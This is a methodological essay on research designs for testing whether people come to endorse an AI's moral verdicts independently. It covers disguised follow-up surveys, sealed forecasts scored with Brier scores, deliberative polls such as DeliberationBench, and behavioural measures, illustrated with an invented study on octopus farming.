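Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by participants telling researchers what the researchers want to hear. This argument is convincing for a follow-up after ten months, but less so for one after two weeks. Teng and colleagues told participants on the first day that a follow-up was coming, then asked them to rate the same eight acts again. Participants who had guessed the study's purpose and wanted to help could have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted both times.

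Two large research projects have measured how much survey participants try to help researchers by giving the answers they expect. In one, published in 2019, the political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson repeated five survey experiments with over 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. This didn't change the results. Even paying people to respond as expected didn't consistently shift their answers in that direction, perhaps because people often can't work out how they would have answered in another condition.

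In a 2018 study, Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth told some participants that the researchers expected a high response and others that they expected a low one. They treated the difference between the two groups' responses as a bound on how far ordinary, unstated hints could shift responses. Across 11 standard economics tasks, the difference averaged 0.13 standard deviations. It rose to about 0.6 standard deviations when the researchers openly asked participants to respond a certain way as a favour.

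For a yes-or-no question like the one about octopus farming, 0.13 standard deviations is about 6 points. That would be a modest part of the AI's 22 points but half of the 12 points that the labelled verdict added to the reasons. A chatbot that keeps arguing for one side may also give a stronger hint about what the researchers expect than ordinary experiments do. It is better to measure the effect in the study itself, by telling a random half of an extra AI group that the researchers expect agreement and the other half that they expect disagreement.

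### A second survey that looks unrelated

Economists who study how information changes opinions sometimes use an obfuscated follow-up, a second survey that appears to have nothing to do with the first. Ingar Haaland and Christopher Roth, for example, have used one in research on attitudes to immigration. People who don't connect the surveys have no reason to give the answer that the first team wanted, or to match what they said before. In the octopus study, it could work like this:

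1. In the first session, ask people to agree that the researchers may invite them to other studies and link their answers.
2. Four weeks later, invite everyone from every group to a survey with a different title and design.
3. Put the octopus question among others about food prices, zoos and fishing quotas, and word it differently.
4. At the end, ask what people think the survey was for and whether it reminded them of an earlier one.
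5. Explain the connection and let them withdraw their answers.

Inviting only the AI group, or using a title like "Animals and technology", would reveal the follow-up's link to the first study. Hiding that link also increases dropout, since researchers can't send reminders that mention the first study. An ethics board will ask why the concealment is necessary, and the consent in step 1 has to be broad enough to cover it.

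To hide the connection further, researchers could ask about a different topic, but they would risk missing most of the effect. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) followed up people who had talked with an AI about conspiracy theories surrounding Charlie Kirk's assassination. The drop in their belief in those theories carried over to other conspiracy theories, but by only about one point.

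Researchers can learn how much the disguise matters by sending half of each group an openly announced follow-up and the other half a disguised one. If 57% of the AI group say "wrong" in the announced survey and 54% in the disguised one, while 48% of the reflection group say it in both, up to 3 points of the 9-point gap between the groups in the announced survey may come from people trying to help or look consistent. Confirming a 3-point difference within the AI group would take about 4,300 people in each half.

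## Predictions of later endorsement, registered in advance

Researchers can also record an AI's moral verdicts, hide them, and see whether people later agree. In the octopus study, 40% of people asked right away said that octopus farming is wrong. If a majority says so in 2036, people can't have got the idea from a verdict that nobody had read. Forecasting at the start which hidden verdicts people will endorse keeps researchers from picking out the successes afterwards.

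Nobody seems to have completed such a study of an AI's moral verdicts. The closest evidence comes from forecasts of public opinion and of experimental results.

### Sealing the verdicts

A study could work like this:

1. Put a fixed list of moral questions to the AI in several wordings, and record its verdicts.
2. For each verdict, write down a population, a survey question, a date, a threshold and a probability.
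3. Deposit the verdicts and forecasts with an archive that will keep them secret, and publish a cryptographic hash of the file. This is a short code computed from the text, and changing a single letter of the text changes the code.
4. State what will happen if the survey is late or changes its method.
5. On the date, run the survey, open the file and score every forecast.

The forecast for the octopus verdict might give a 70% chance that over half of American adults will answer "wrong" in a national survey in 2036. Without a threshold, researchers could describe a rise from 40% to 45% as people coming to share the AI's view. A team could also seal several contradictory forecasts and open only the one that came true, so the archive has to list every forecast it receives.

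An AI's moral verdict is a separate claim from its forecast of whether people will come to agree. An AI might answer that octopus farming is wrong but give only a 20% chance that most people will ever agree. If they don't, the forecast was good, but that doesn't support the verdict. Opinion can also shift without anyone changing their mind, because some of the adults of 2036 are children now.

### Forecasts that bring about what they predict

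If newspapers report that an AI expects most Americans to oppose octopus farming by 2036, some readers may adopt that view because they expect it to prevail. Campaigners could also use the forecast to raise money. Sealing the forecast prevents both, but it doesn't stop the model from giving the same verdict to anyone who asks.

As with the control group that had encountered the AI's case, exposure to that case could change the result. If a fifth of Americans encountered it before 2036, agreement would be 52.4% instead of the 48% without AI. The forecast of a majority would then come true only because of the AI.

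Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, simulated a feedback loop of this kind. They trained language models on texts from each century since the thirteenth to stand in for the people of the time. In one test, an AI learned its values from these stand-ins, the stand-ins then learned from the AI's output, and the researchers compared the resulting changes in values with the historical ones. They worry that such a loop could lock in a society's present moral mistakes. The loop would also make the AI's forecasts look better than they are, since people who have absorbed its values will tend to endorse its verdicts.

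Researchers could seal the verdicts of a model that the public can't use, but this helps only if the popular chatbots answer differently. So they should ask those chatbots the same questions every year and report any shared verdicts separately. A quicker option is to seal a forecast of what a reflection control group will say next month. That leaves little time for AI influence to spread, but it tests only what people conclude after ten minutes of thought.

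### What a forecast has to beat

The simplest benchmark is present opinion. If 40% of people say a practice is wrong today, the forecast for 2036 is also 40%. Another benchmark extends the existing trend. If that share has been rising by half a point a year, the forecast is 45%. An AI that also predicts 45% may only have extrapolated the trend.

Human forecasters are a third benchmark, but possibly a weak one. *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* describes a tournament in which 86 teams of social scientists registered monthly forecasts for a year. On average they were no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. The teams that used simpler models and earlier data did better. An AI should therefore have to outperform simple statistical models as well as experts.

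### Scoring several verdicts

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. For each verdict, let p be the forecast probability that a majority will endorse it, and let o be 1 if a majority does and 0 if not. The score is the average of (p − o)² across verdicts, so lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, which *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) equates with random guessing.

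In this invented example, the no-change forecast assigns a 90% chance of majority support to each verdict that has it now and a 10% chance to each of the others.

| Verdict | Agree now | AI's forecast | Majority in 2036? | AI's squared error | No-change squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogfighting is wrong | 95% | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Paying women less for the same work is wrong | 92% | 98% | Yes | 0.0004 | 0.01 |
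| Secretly reading a partner's messages is wrong | 75% | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| Farming octopuses for food is wrong | 40% | 70% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Keeping parrots in cages is wrong | 35% | 60% | No | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Eating pork is wrong | 10% | 10% | No | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | | 0.077 | 0.143 |

The AI's score of 0.077 looks excellent mostly because it includes questions that anyone could have answered. On octopuses and parrots, the AI scores 0.225, barely better than if it had said 50% both times. Adding 20 more verdicts like the one on dogfighting would improve its overall score to 0.018, even though the AI would have shown no more foresight.

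The AI's lead over the no-change forecast also depends on a single question. If the verdict on octopus farming had fallen just short of majority support, the AI would have scored 0.144 and the no-change forecast 0.01. A serious test needs dozens of verdicts that most people now reject, and researchers should decide beforehand to score these separately. The verdicts must also cover unrelated topics. Opinions on farming octopuses, squid and crabs will probably rise or fall together, so three successes there would count for little more than one.

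### Forecasting moral opinion from the arguments

The best evidence that anyone can forecast moral opinion comes from Swedish research that didn't involve AI. In 2019 Pontus Strimling, Irina Vartanova, Fredrik Jansson and Kimmo Eriksson proposed that a moral opinion gains ground if arguments about harm and fairness support it, because these arguments appeal to both liberals and conservatives. Arguments from authority or purity appeal mainly to conservatives. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* reports that the team compared this theory with over 40 years of polls on 74 issues and found a very clear connection. Support for same-sex marriage, which rests on fairness, rose quickly. Opinion on euthanasia changed more slowly because both sides have powerful arguments.

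Those polls already existed, so the theory could explain them but not forecast them. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) then registered forecasts for 102 opinions before the next wave of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults.

They first measured each opinion's argument advantage. Participants ticked which arguments on a list, such as "someone acts unfairly", justified their own view and which the other side would use. If, on average, 50% of participants tick each harm or fairness argument as a reason to oppose octopus farming and 20% as a reason to support it, opposition has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

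The forecast then moves opinion by a fixed amount a year on a scale that keeps percentages between 0 and 100. If y is the share of people who hold the opinion,

ln(y / (1 − y)) after t years = ln(y / (1 − y)) now + 0.24 × argument advantage × t.

For octopus farming, with 40% agreement and an advantage of 0.3, the starting value is −0.41. Ten years add 0.72, which gives about 0.31, or 58% agreement. With an advantage of only 0.1, agreement would reach just 46%. Both figures apply only if people discuss octopus farming, since Strimling told Nautilus that effective arguments move public opinion only when people are discussing the question.

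The table gives typical errors in percentage points, calculated as the square roots of the paper's average squared errors.

| Forecast | From arguments | From the trend | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 opinion, from data up to 2010 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 2021 opinion, registered in advance | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| 2021 opinion, without 14 items affected by the news | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

The first row is a test on past data. The researchers measured the arguments after most of that change had happened, so people may have credited the winning side with better arguments because it was winning. The registered forecast avoids this problem. It met the researchers' criterion for success by beating the no-change forecast by more than chance would explain. However, its typical error was only 0.3 points smaller than that of the no-change forecast, and it did no better than the trend.

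It did better on direction, which it got right for 68% of the survey's 60 opinions, compared with 60% for the trend. That is a difference of about five opinions. Many of the 60 concern the same themes, such as abortion or free speech, so they are not 60 independent tests.

The 14 items in the last row concern police violence, the treatment of African Americans, and free speech for racists and for people who advocate military rule. The murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol may have shifted opinion on these issues. Leaving the items out is reasonable, but Strimling and colleagues decided to do so only after seeing the results.

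The pandemic also delayed the survey by a year, so the researchers had to extend their two-year forecasts to three years. The survey moved from face-to-face interviews to the web because of the pandemic, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. The researchers had also corrected an error, which slightly changed all the registered predictions, and the paper gives the corrected ones. In a sealed study, it would be best to score both the original and the corrected predictions.

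This research supplies a rival explanation for why people might come to endorse an AI's verdicts. If those verdicts rest mostly on harm and fairness, the theory would predict that more people will endorse them in, say, ten years, even if the verdicts are mistaken, because arguments about harm and fairness spread more easily than others. Argument advantage should therefore be one of the benchmarks. A verdict that gains support despite poor argument advantage would be a more interesting success.

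### Language models as forecasters

In 2019 the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt proposed that researchers routinely collect predictions before they run a study. Researchers can then tell how surprising the results are, even though people who already know an outcome tend to think they would have expected it.

Language models now make such predictions about as well as people do. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, a study led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The model's predictions of 469 effects were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. The correlation stayed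 high for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't just remembering results.

GPT-4 was much worse at predicting how large the effects would be. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that its estimates were about twice the real size. This is a serious fault when forecasting whether agreement will pass a threshold. In the octopus study, unaided reflection raised agreement from 40% to 48%. A model that doubled the effect would predict 56% and wrongly forecast a majority.

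Moral subjects may also be harder than average. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports correct predictions for 78% of 276 field experiments in economics, but significant difficulty with experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that model-simulated survey respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal when they are not. A forecaster that overstated agreement in this way would give too many probabilities near 0 or 100%, and a single wrong forecast of 99% adds 0.98 to the total squared error.

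Models can also predict how an experiment affects groups that talk before deciding. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o simulate discussions of foreign-policy decisions. The simulated effects had the same direction as the human ones in five of six comparisons. But the human results came out in 2022, and GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, so the data may include those results.

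Ghenis tested models on changes in moral and political opinion, using 16 questions from the General Social Survey. For one of them, GPT-4o had to predict what share of Americans would say in 2024 that same-sex relations are not wrong. Its prompt showed a rise from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. It predicted 69%, but the survey found 55%. Some of the drop from 62% may come from changes in how the survey reached people. Still, GPT-4o seems to have extended the trend and missed the reversal, which a forecaster would have needed real insight to predict.

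Other forecasts in the study started from 2010, with the later figures left out of the prompt. They are a weaker test because a model trained on text up to 2021 could already have learned how opinion moved for most of the decade after 2010.

The historical models in *ProgressGym* have this problem too. Qiu and colleagues tested whether an AI that learns from successive centuries can anticipate the values of later ones. Some versions followed each century's values, and others extended the direction of change. Extending the change scored higher with one training method (29.5 against 23.3 on the benchmark's scale), but following scored slightly higher with another (31.7 against 31.3). The researchers call these results exploratory. They built every historical model from Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text, so even the thirteenth-century model may have contained information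 about the abolition of slavery. The scoring also counts movement towards later values as progress, whether or not those values were better.

### Predicting opinion and judging well

Some people argue that if an AI could predict every moral belief a person would hold after learning various facts and hearing various arguments, it would have to be at least as good at moral reasoning as that person. This is harder than forecasting a poll. To predict what someone would think of octopus farming after a month of study, the AI has to work out which considerations would persuade them and which they would dismiss as misleading.

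But predicting a judgment doesn't require sharing it or knowing whether it is right. A defence lawyer may predict exactly how a prejudiced jury will decide, but her skill is no reason to think the verdict just. She may even understand the jurors' reasoning perfectly without being able to say what a fair jury should decide. Bickley makes the broader point about experiments that a system can predict human responses without understanding human behaviour.

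How much this objection matters depends on what moral facts are. On one view, they are facts about what people would value under ideal conditions, such as full information and unlimited time to think. If an AI predicted those values correctly, its prediction would also be correct about the moral facts. On another view, moral facts don't depend on anyone's attitudes, so an AI could perfectly predict everyone's informed judgment and that judgment could still be wrong. A majority in 2036 wouldn't settle the octopus question on either view, because the adults of 2036 won't be ideally informed.

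Carl Shulman, who researches advanced AI, has proposed testing how an AI reasons instead of whether people come to agree with it. Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or general approaches to reasoning. One might give more weight to intuitions and another to simple theories. Developers would see which approach does best on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then trust its answers to moral questions.

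This avoids self-fulfilling forecasts, since an AI can't make a theorem true by persuading people of it. An AI could also pass the test and then defend a verdict that nearly everyone rejects. With sealed forecasts, a correct but unpopular verdict would look like a failure.

The plan's weak point is the step from checkable questions to moral ones. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the plan is arguably the most promising one available, but accepts that good reasoning in science may not be good reasoning in ethics, and that reaching the right moral view may require starting from the right intuitions. An approach that gives intuitions little weight might do best in physics, where experiments can replace them, but do badly on the ethics of octopus farming, where no experiment shows how much an animal's suffering matters. Two approaches could also do equally well on every checkable question but lead to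 opposite conclusions about octopus farming, and the test couldn't settle which to use.

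## Human panels that deliberate without AI

Researchers can find out what better-informed people think of an AI's verdict without waiting until 2036. They can bring a few hundred people together for a weekend, give them the evidence on octopus farming and let them argue about it without AI. This makes up for a weakness of the reflection control group, whose members can't learn what 300 sentience studies found by reflecting for ten minutes.

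The best-known way to do this is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Going by the descriptions in the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* and by Fishkin and Luskin, a poll on octopus farming would run like this:

1. Draw a random, representative sample of the public and ask them whether octopus farming is wrong.
2. Invite them to a weekend event and send them a briefing with the arguments for and against. Publish the briefing too.
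3. Question them again when they arrive.
4. Randomly assign them to small groups with trained moderators.
5. Have each group choose questions for opposing experts and politicians, who answer them in front of everyone.
6. Ask the original questions again.

The survey on arrival shows how much people changed their minds at home, before the discussions. The first survey also lets researchers check whether the people who attended the weekend had different views from those who declined.

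Participants don't have to agree, and the result is the change in their individual answers. A citizens' jury is smaller, typically 12 to 25 people, and tries to reach a collective verdict.

### Comparing a panel with an AI

Researchers can compare the panel's final opinion with the AI's verdict, or the panel's shift in opinion with the shift among people who talk to the AI. In this invented example, the AI answers "wrong" to both questions.

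| | Panel, before and after | AI users, before and after | Panel majority shares the AI's verdict? | Shifts in the same direction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming octopuses for food | 40% to 46% | 40% to 70% | No | Yes |
| Secretly reading a partner's messages | 75% to 62% | 75% to 88% | Yes | No |

Comparing verdicts tests for independent convergence. Most of the panel rejects the AI's verdict on octopus farming and accepts its verdict on reading messages.

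Comparing shifts in opinion tests whether the AI influences people as a balanced discussion would. On octopus farming, the AI moves people in the same direction as the panel discussion, but five times as far. On reading messages, the panel becomes more lenient, perhaps because it heard from someone who had discovered her partner's plan to hurt her, while the AI makes people stricter. Here the two tests give opposite answers on both questions, so the claim that "the AI matched the panel" is ambiguous unless the writer names the test.

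### DeliberationBench

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares shifts in opinion on 65 proposals from four American polls by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has run over 150 such polls.

| Poll | Year | American participants | Proposals used |
|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room | 2019 | 523 | Taxes and benefits |
| America in One Room: Climate and Energy | 2021 | 962 | Emissions and energy sources |
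| America in One Room: Democratic Reform | 2022 | 582 | Voting rules |
| Meta Community Forum | 2023 | 393 | How chatbots should behave |

The team then recruited 4,088 Americans on Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1). Three quarters discussed their topic with the chatbot, for ten minutes on average. The control group, the other quarter, talked with it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. In the policy conversations, the chatbots' only instruction was not to reveal the model's name or maker. The researchers didn't tell the chatbots to persuade anyone.

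About 44% of the people who discussed policy felt that the conversation had changed their views. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain it after the AI conversations. This association was significant for the three America in One Room polls (p = 0.02) and for the Meta forum (p = 0.01), where p is the chance of seeing an association at least this strong if there were none. In the travel group, neither association was significant (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26).

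The six models had about the same effect on opinions, even though participants liked some far more than others. For example, participants rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most qualities, but it changed their opinions about as much.

In the polls, the difference between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points (p = 0.02). But after the AI conversations it was 0.03 points wider, a change that could easily be chance (p = 0.71). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more often than a political opponent would, which would be a form of mirroring. They didn't test this explanation.

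### Why the shifts might match

A panel and an AI can move people in the same direction for different reasons. The octopus panel might turn against farming because the industry's expert couldn't explain how farms would slaughter the animals humanely, while the AI's users might do so because they read about sentience. Hewitt and colleagues accept that matching shifts don't show a common cause.

The paper claims that the travel group rules out the effect of people thinking about the issue by themselves, but ruling that out would require a reflection control group.

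The result for the travel group is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a significant association in one group and a non-significant one in another don't prove that the associations differ. If both groups' associations were positive and equally precise, a rough calculation from the published p-values gives the difference between the groups a p-value of about 0.26 for the America in One Room proposals and 0.31 for the chatbot ones, so it could easily be chance. If the travel group's associations were instead negative, the p-values would be about 0.03 and 0.01. A direct test would settle this, and the data are public.

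The same rough calculation supports the contrast in partisan gaps, where the polls and the AI conversations differ by 0.34 points (p ≈ 0.03). But the analysis of partisan gaps wasn't preregistered, so it needs repeating.

None of the 65 proposals is about whether something is morally wrong, though a few come close, such as one on whether people should be able to use chatbots in their relationships without telling the other person. More than half are about chatbots, whose developers have an interest in the answers. A match on the corporate tax rate is also weak evidence of how an AI would influence views on octopus farming.

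### What the models may have learned about the polls

The four polls took place before the release of the models that Hewitt and colleagues tested, so the models' training data may include the results. It may also include the briefings, which the lab publishes. A chatbot that learned a briefing's arguments could repeat them to its users and change their views as the briefing changed the panel's. The match would then show that the same arguments persuaded both groups.

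Knowing a poll's result doesn't seem to enable models to reproduce it. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll about whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. All six knew that the panel had recommended finishing them. The models then played 498 members of the public, using real people's survey records, and discussed the question in groups of six.

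Among people in the real poll who chose a side, support for finishing the reactors was 57.0% at first, 59.3% after the presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after the three-day session. In the simulations, every model ended with a majority against finishing them. Giving the plant a fictional name, to keep the models from using information about the real result, moved no model more than 2 points closer to the real panel. The agents ended up with similar opinions even when they couldn't see what the others wrote.

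Models also do badly on one of DeliberationBench's polls. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, gave five models the profiles of participants in the 2019 America in One Room poll and had them read balanced briefings. The real participants' hostility towards the other party fell by 0.21 points on a 0–10 scale. With GPT-5.1, the simulated participants' hostility rose by 0.50 points. With DeepSeek V3 it hardly changed, and with the other three models it fell five to seven times as much as the real participants' did.

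These failures make it less likely that memorized poll results explain the match in DeliberationBench. They don't rule it out, because a chatbot could give real people advice that matches a poll's result even if it can't simulate the poll's participants. The failures also mean that researchers can't save money by replacing the human panel with simulated citizens.

### Correcting a correlation for noise

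Random error in two sets of measurements makes the correlation between them look weaker than it is. Hewitt and colleagues note that their correlations are probably too low for this reason. Charles Spearman, an early statistician of psychology, published a correction in 1904:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(R₁ × R₂).

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of measurements. Reliability here is the share of the question-to-question variation in measured shifts that reflects real differences rather than chance.

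Suppose researchers measure shifts on 40 moral questions. For each question, 100 people talk to the AI, and their individual changes have a standard deviation of 2 points. Chance then adds 2² / 100 = 0.04 to the variance of the average shifts. If the measured shifts have a variance of 0.08, half of it is noise and R₁ is 0.5. The panel has 400 people, so with the same standard deviation chance adds only 0.01. If the panel's shifts have a variance of 0.05, R₂ is 0.8. An observed correlation of 0.40 becomes

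0.40 / √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.63.

With 40 questions, the 95% interval for the observed correlation runs from 0.10 to 0.63. Dividing both ends by √(0.5 × 0.8) gives 0.16 to 1.00 for the corrected correlation, so the true association could be anywhere from very weak to perfect. The correction also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, and it can't remove the effect of a shared cause such as a published briefing.

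Noise would also make any real association harder to detect in DeliberationBench's travel group. About 85 people per topic talked about travel, while about 255 discussed policy, so chance adds about three times as much variance to the travel group's average shifts.

The calculation so far accounts only for chance differences in who takes part. A second octopus panel, with other moderators and experts, might move differently even if its members were just like the first panel's. Running two separate panels and correlating their shifts is therefore a better way to estimate R₂. If that correlation is 0.6, even an AI whose effects matched everything the panels have in common would be expected to correlate with either panel at only √0.6, or about 0.77. An observed correlation of 0.7 would then be close to the highest that could be expected.

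### Whether separate panels agree

In *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021) compared three citizens' juries on wind farms in Scotland, with 47 members in all. The juries had the same task, timetable and facilitators, and mostly the same expert witnesses. The table gives their average opinion of wind power, from −12 (most negative) to 12 (most positive).

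| Jury | Local wind farms | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldstream | None | 2.7 | 0.9 | −1.9 |
| Helensburgh | Proposed | 0.4 | −8.2 | −8.6 |
| Aberfeldy | In operation | 4.3 | 2.3 | −2.0 |

An AI that favoured wind power would have agreed with the Aberfeldy jury and disagreed with the Helensburgh jury. But all three juries became more negative on this scale and on two others about local wind farms and planning, so they agreed much more on the direction of change than on the final answer. Some of these changes were small enough to be due to chance.

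Thompson and colleagues chose towns with different experience of wind farms, so the juries weren't meant to be copies of each other. The Helensburgh jury was also unbalanced, because the people who didn't turn up were mostly moderate supporters of wind power. Its one supporter of wind farms reported feeling like "the only one". Three juries drawn at random from the whole country would probably have ended with more similar views.

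*Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan et al., 2019) provides more direct evidence on moral questions, although from very short discussions. People at a public event in Buenos Aires rated how acceptable four actions were, from 0 to 10. The 1,096 groups of three then had two minutes per case to agree on a rating if they could. One case was an abortion at 20 weeks, in a country where it is legal and safe. Among the groups that agreed on a rating, a quarter chose 1 or less and a quarter chose 8 or more. An AI that called the abortion acceptable would thus have agreed with many groups and disagreed with many others.

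Averages over many groups were steadier. In another case, researchers delete a program that seems self-aware and has asked them not to. In Buenos Aires, people rating the deletion alone gave it 6.6 on average, and groups that reached agreement gave it 7.2. In Vancouver, where 194 groups judged the same case, the averages were 7.2 and 8.1. The group averages in both cities leave out the groups that couldn't agree. When people in Buenos Aires gave their own ratings again after the discussion, the average was 6.8, close to the original 6.6.

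Discussion didn't reliably make people more moderate either. The group's average opinion became more extreme in 41.1% of the debates and less extreme in 42.5%. Some people with extreme views would have changed their minds even without discussion. When Navajas and colleagues had 98 students rate the cases twice without discussing them, 12.8% of those with extreme views changed their minds, compared with 45.5% after discussion.

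A single small group is therefore a poor standard for judging an AI. A deliberative poll with 500 people in 50 groups is much better because the quirks of individual groups tend to cancel out, though any bias in the shared briefing remains.

Panels can also be consistent because their members are stubborn. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, reconvened the same online juries for similar cases, under new pseudonyms so that members didn't realise they had met before. The juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion hardened the majority's initial opinion. Two panels on octopus farming could agree for the same reason. If 60% of each panel opposed farming at the start, both might end at 75% without having learned anything.

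### Briefings, experts and moderators

The views of a panel without AI still depend on who chose its information. In the Scottish juries, opinion of wind power fell by 3.1 points on the first day, when the witnesses spoke, and by only 0.8 on the second, when the jurors deliberated. The witnesses included as many opponents of wind power as supporters. Thompson and colleagues think jurors became more sceptical because the subject was more complicated than they had expected, but observers also noticed that witnesses could sway jurors considerably. Most of the witnesses were the same in all three towns, so the shared move against wind power may partly reflect how well each witness spoke.

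Pielke recalls in *Can democratic deliberation help the practice of democracy?* that he, Eva Lövbrand and Silke Beck argued that experts who run deliberative events may lead the public while appearing to consult it. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people who write briefings have to choose what to include, and that no neutral standpoint exists for making that choice. If the octopus panel's briefing gives four pages to sentience and one to the fishing industry, that emphasis may lead the panel to agree with an AI that shares it.

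Researchers can measure how much a briefing influences a panel's conclusions. Two teams, each with an advocate from both sides, could write separate briefings, and researchers could randomly assign panels to one or the other. Another group could read a briefing without meeting to discuss it. Research cited by Thompson and colleagues found that in Ireland in 2011, people who received only the information packs changed their opinions less than those who also deliberated.

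Researchers should also assign moderators to groups at random. If each of 20 moderators leads three groups, researchers can check whether groups with the same moderator end up with more similar views than groups with different ones. Moderators shouldn't know the AI's verdict, because they might unintentionally give more time to speakers who agree with it.

### Keeping the panel free of AI

An AI can influence a panel through the organisers and experts as well as through participants' private use of chatbots. An organiser might ask a chatbot to draft the octopus briefing, and an expert might use one to prepare answers. The panel could then reach the AI's verdict from the AI's arguments, even if every participant truthfully reported that they hadn't used AI. Organisers should therefore write the briefing from named sources without a chatbot's help, and ask the experts to prepare the same way.

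Breaks between sessions are harder to control. In 2013 and 2014, the Scottish juries each met on two Saturdays, two or three weeks apart, and 88% of the jurors looked for more information in between. They used the official handbook, the witnesses' written answers, friends, family and the internet. Jurors today might well ask a chatbot. Holding the whole event over one weekend shortens the gap, and a human researcher on call could answer factual questions and circulate each answer to everyone.

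Software may also moderate the discussion. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, mention AI systems as one possible way to divide speaking time and manage the flow of conversation. If an AI moderator only keeps time and invites quiet people to speak, it probably has little effect on the verdict. If it suggests considerations that a group has missed, it could supply part of the AI's argument. A study of independent convergence should publish everything the moderator tells the groups, or use a human moderator instead.

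### When an AI mediates

Some systems put an AI at the centre of the discussion to help people agree. The best-known is the Habermas Machine from Google DeepMind, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler and colleagues explain how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
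3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as in an election and shows the group the winners.
5. The group ranks these and criticises the favourite, and the system repeats the process with the criticisms included.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) tested an AI system with 5,734 participants. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators and often moved towards a shared view. Groups were less divided afterwards, but according to the paper's summary, sharing opinions alone didn't have this effect.

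This is a good result for a tool that helps people find common ground, but it isn't independent convergence, because everyone read AI-written statements that the system had chosen for their predicted approval by the group. The Habermas Machine can influence the result even without a verdict of its own, since a group may accept several different compromises and the system decides which ones the group sees. After processing the criticisms, it also gave minority opinions more than proportional weight, which may be desirable but is still a choice about whose views count.

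Even an AI that only helps people think can change the course of a discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), when people first reflected with an AI's guidance, more of their change in opinion happened before they met their group. The paper notes that this early change could come from real reflection or from unwanted steering by the AI.

An opposite-direction test could measure how much an AI mediator steers people. Suppose the mediator produces two drafts on octopus farming that it predicts a group will like equally, one allowing farms under strict rules and one banning them until more research is done. Researchers could show each draft to a random half of the groups. If 80% of people endorse whichever draft they see, the policy they endorse depends on which draft they were shown.

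## Endorsement measured by what people do and pay

Marta gives up nothing by ticking "wrong", and she might do it to please the researchers or to look kind. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) contrasts the "cheap talk" of stated attitudes with donations, which require people to give up money or time. The voting intentions in Lyu and colleagues' study and the punishment ratings in Teng and colleagues' study are also cheap talk.

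Researchers can instead watch what people do when a verdict has practical consequences.

| What people do | How researchers score it | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Donate part of a bonus | Share of the bonus given | Income, habits of giving, trust in the charity |
| Buy food | Share of purchases containing meat | Taste, price, habit, what the canteen sells |
| Sign a petition under their own name | Signed or not | Wish to look good, fear of being identified |
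| Give up money to follow a rule | Money forgone | Need for money, fear of getting caught |
| Choose for others, such as which lunch the next group gets | Share who pick the option that fits the verdict | Guesses about what the others would like |

The chooser gives up nothing in the last measure, so it is worse at screening out polite agreement, but the choice still affects someone else. Food purchases are a better test of people's views on the ethics of meat than of their views on octopus farming. No octopus farms are in business, so a person who opposes them can eat wild octopus without contradicting herself.

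With random assignment, income and habits don't bias a comparison of group averages, but they do limit what we can infer from one person's action. A student who keeps her bonus may agree that she should help the poor but need the money for rent, or she may already give more than anyone else in the study.

### Donations after a moral argument

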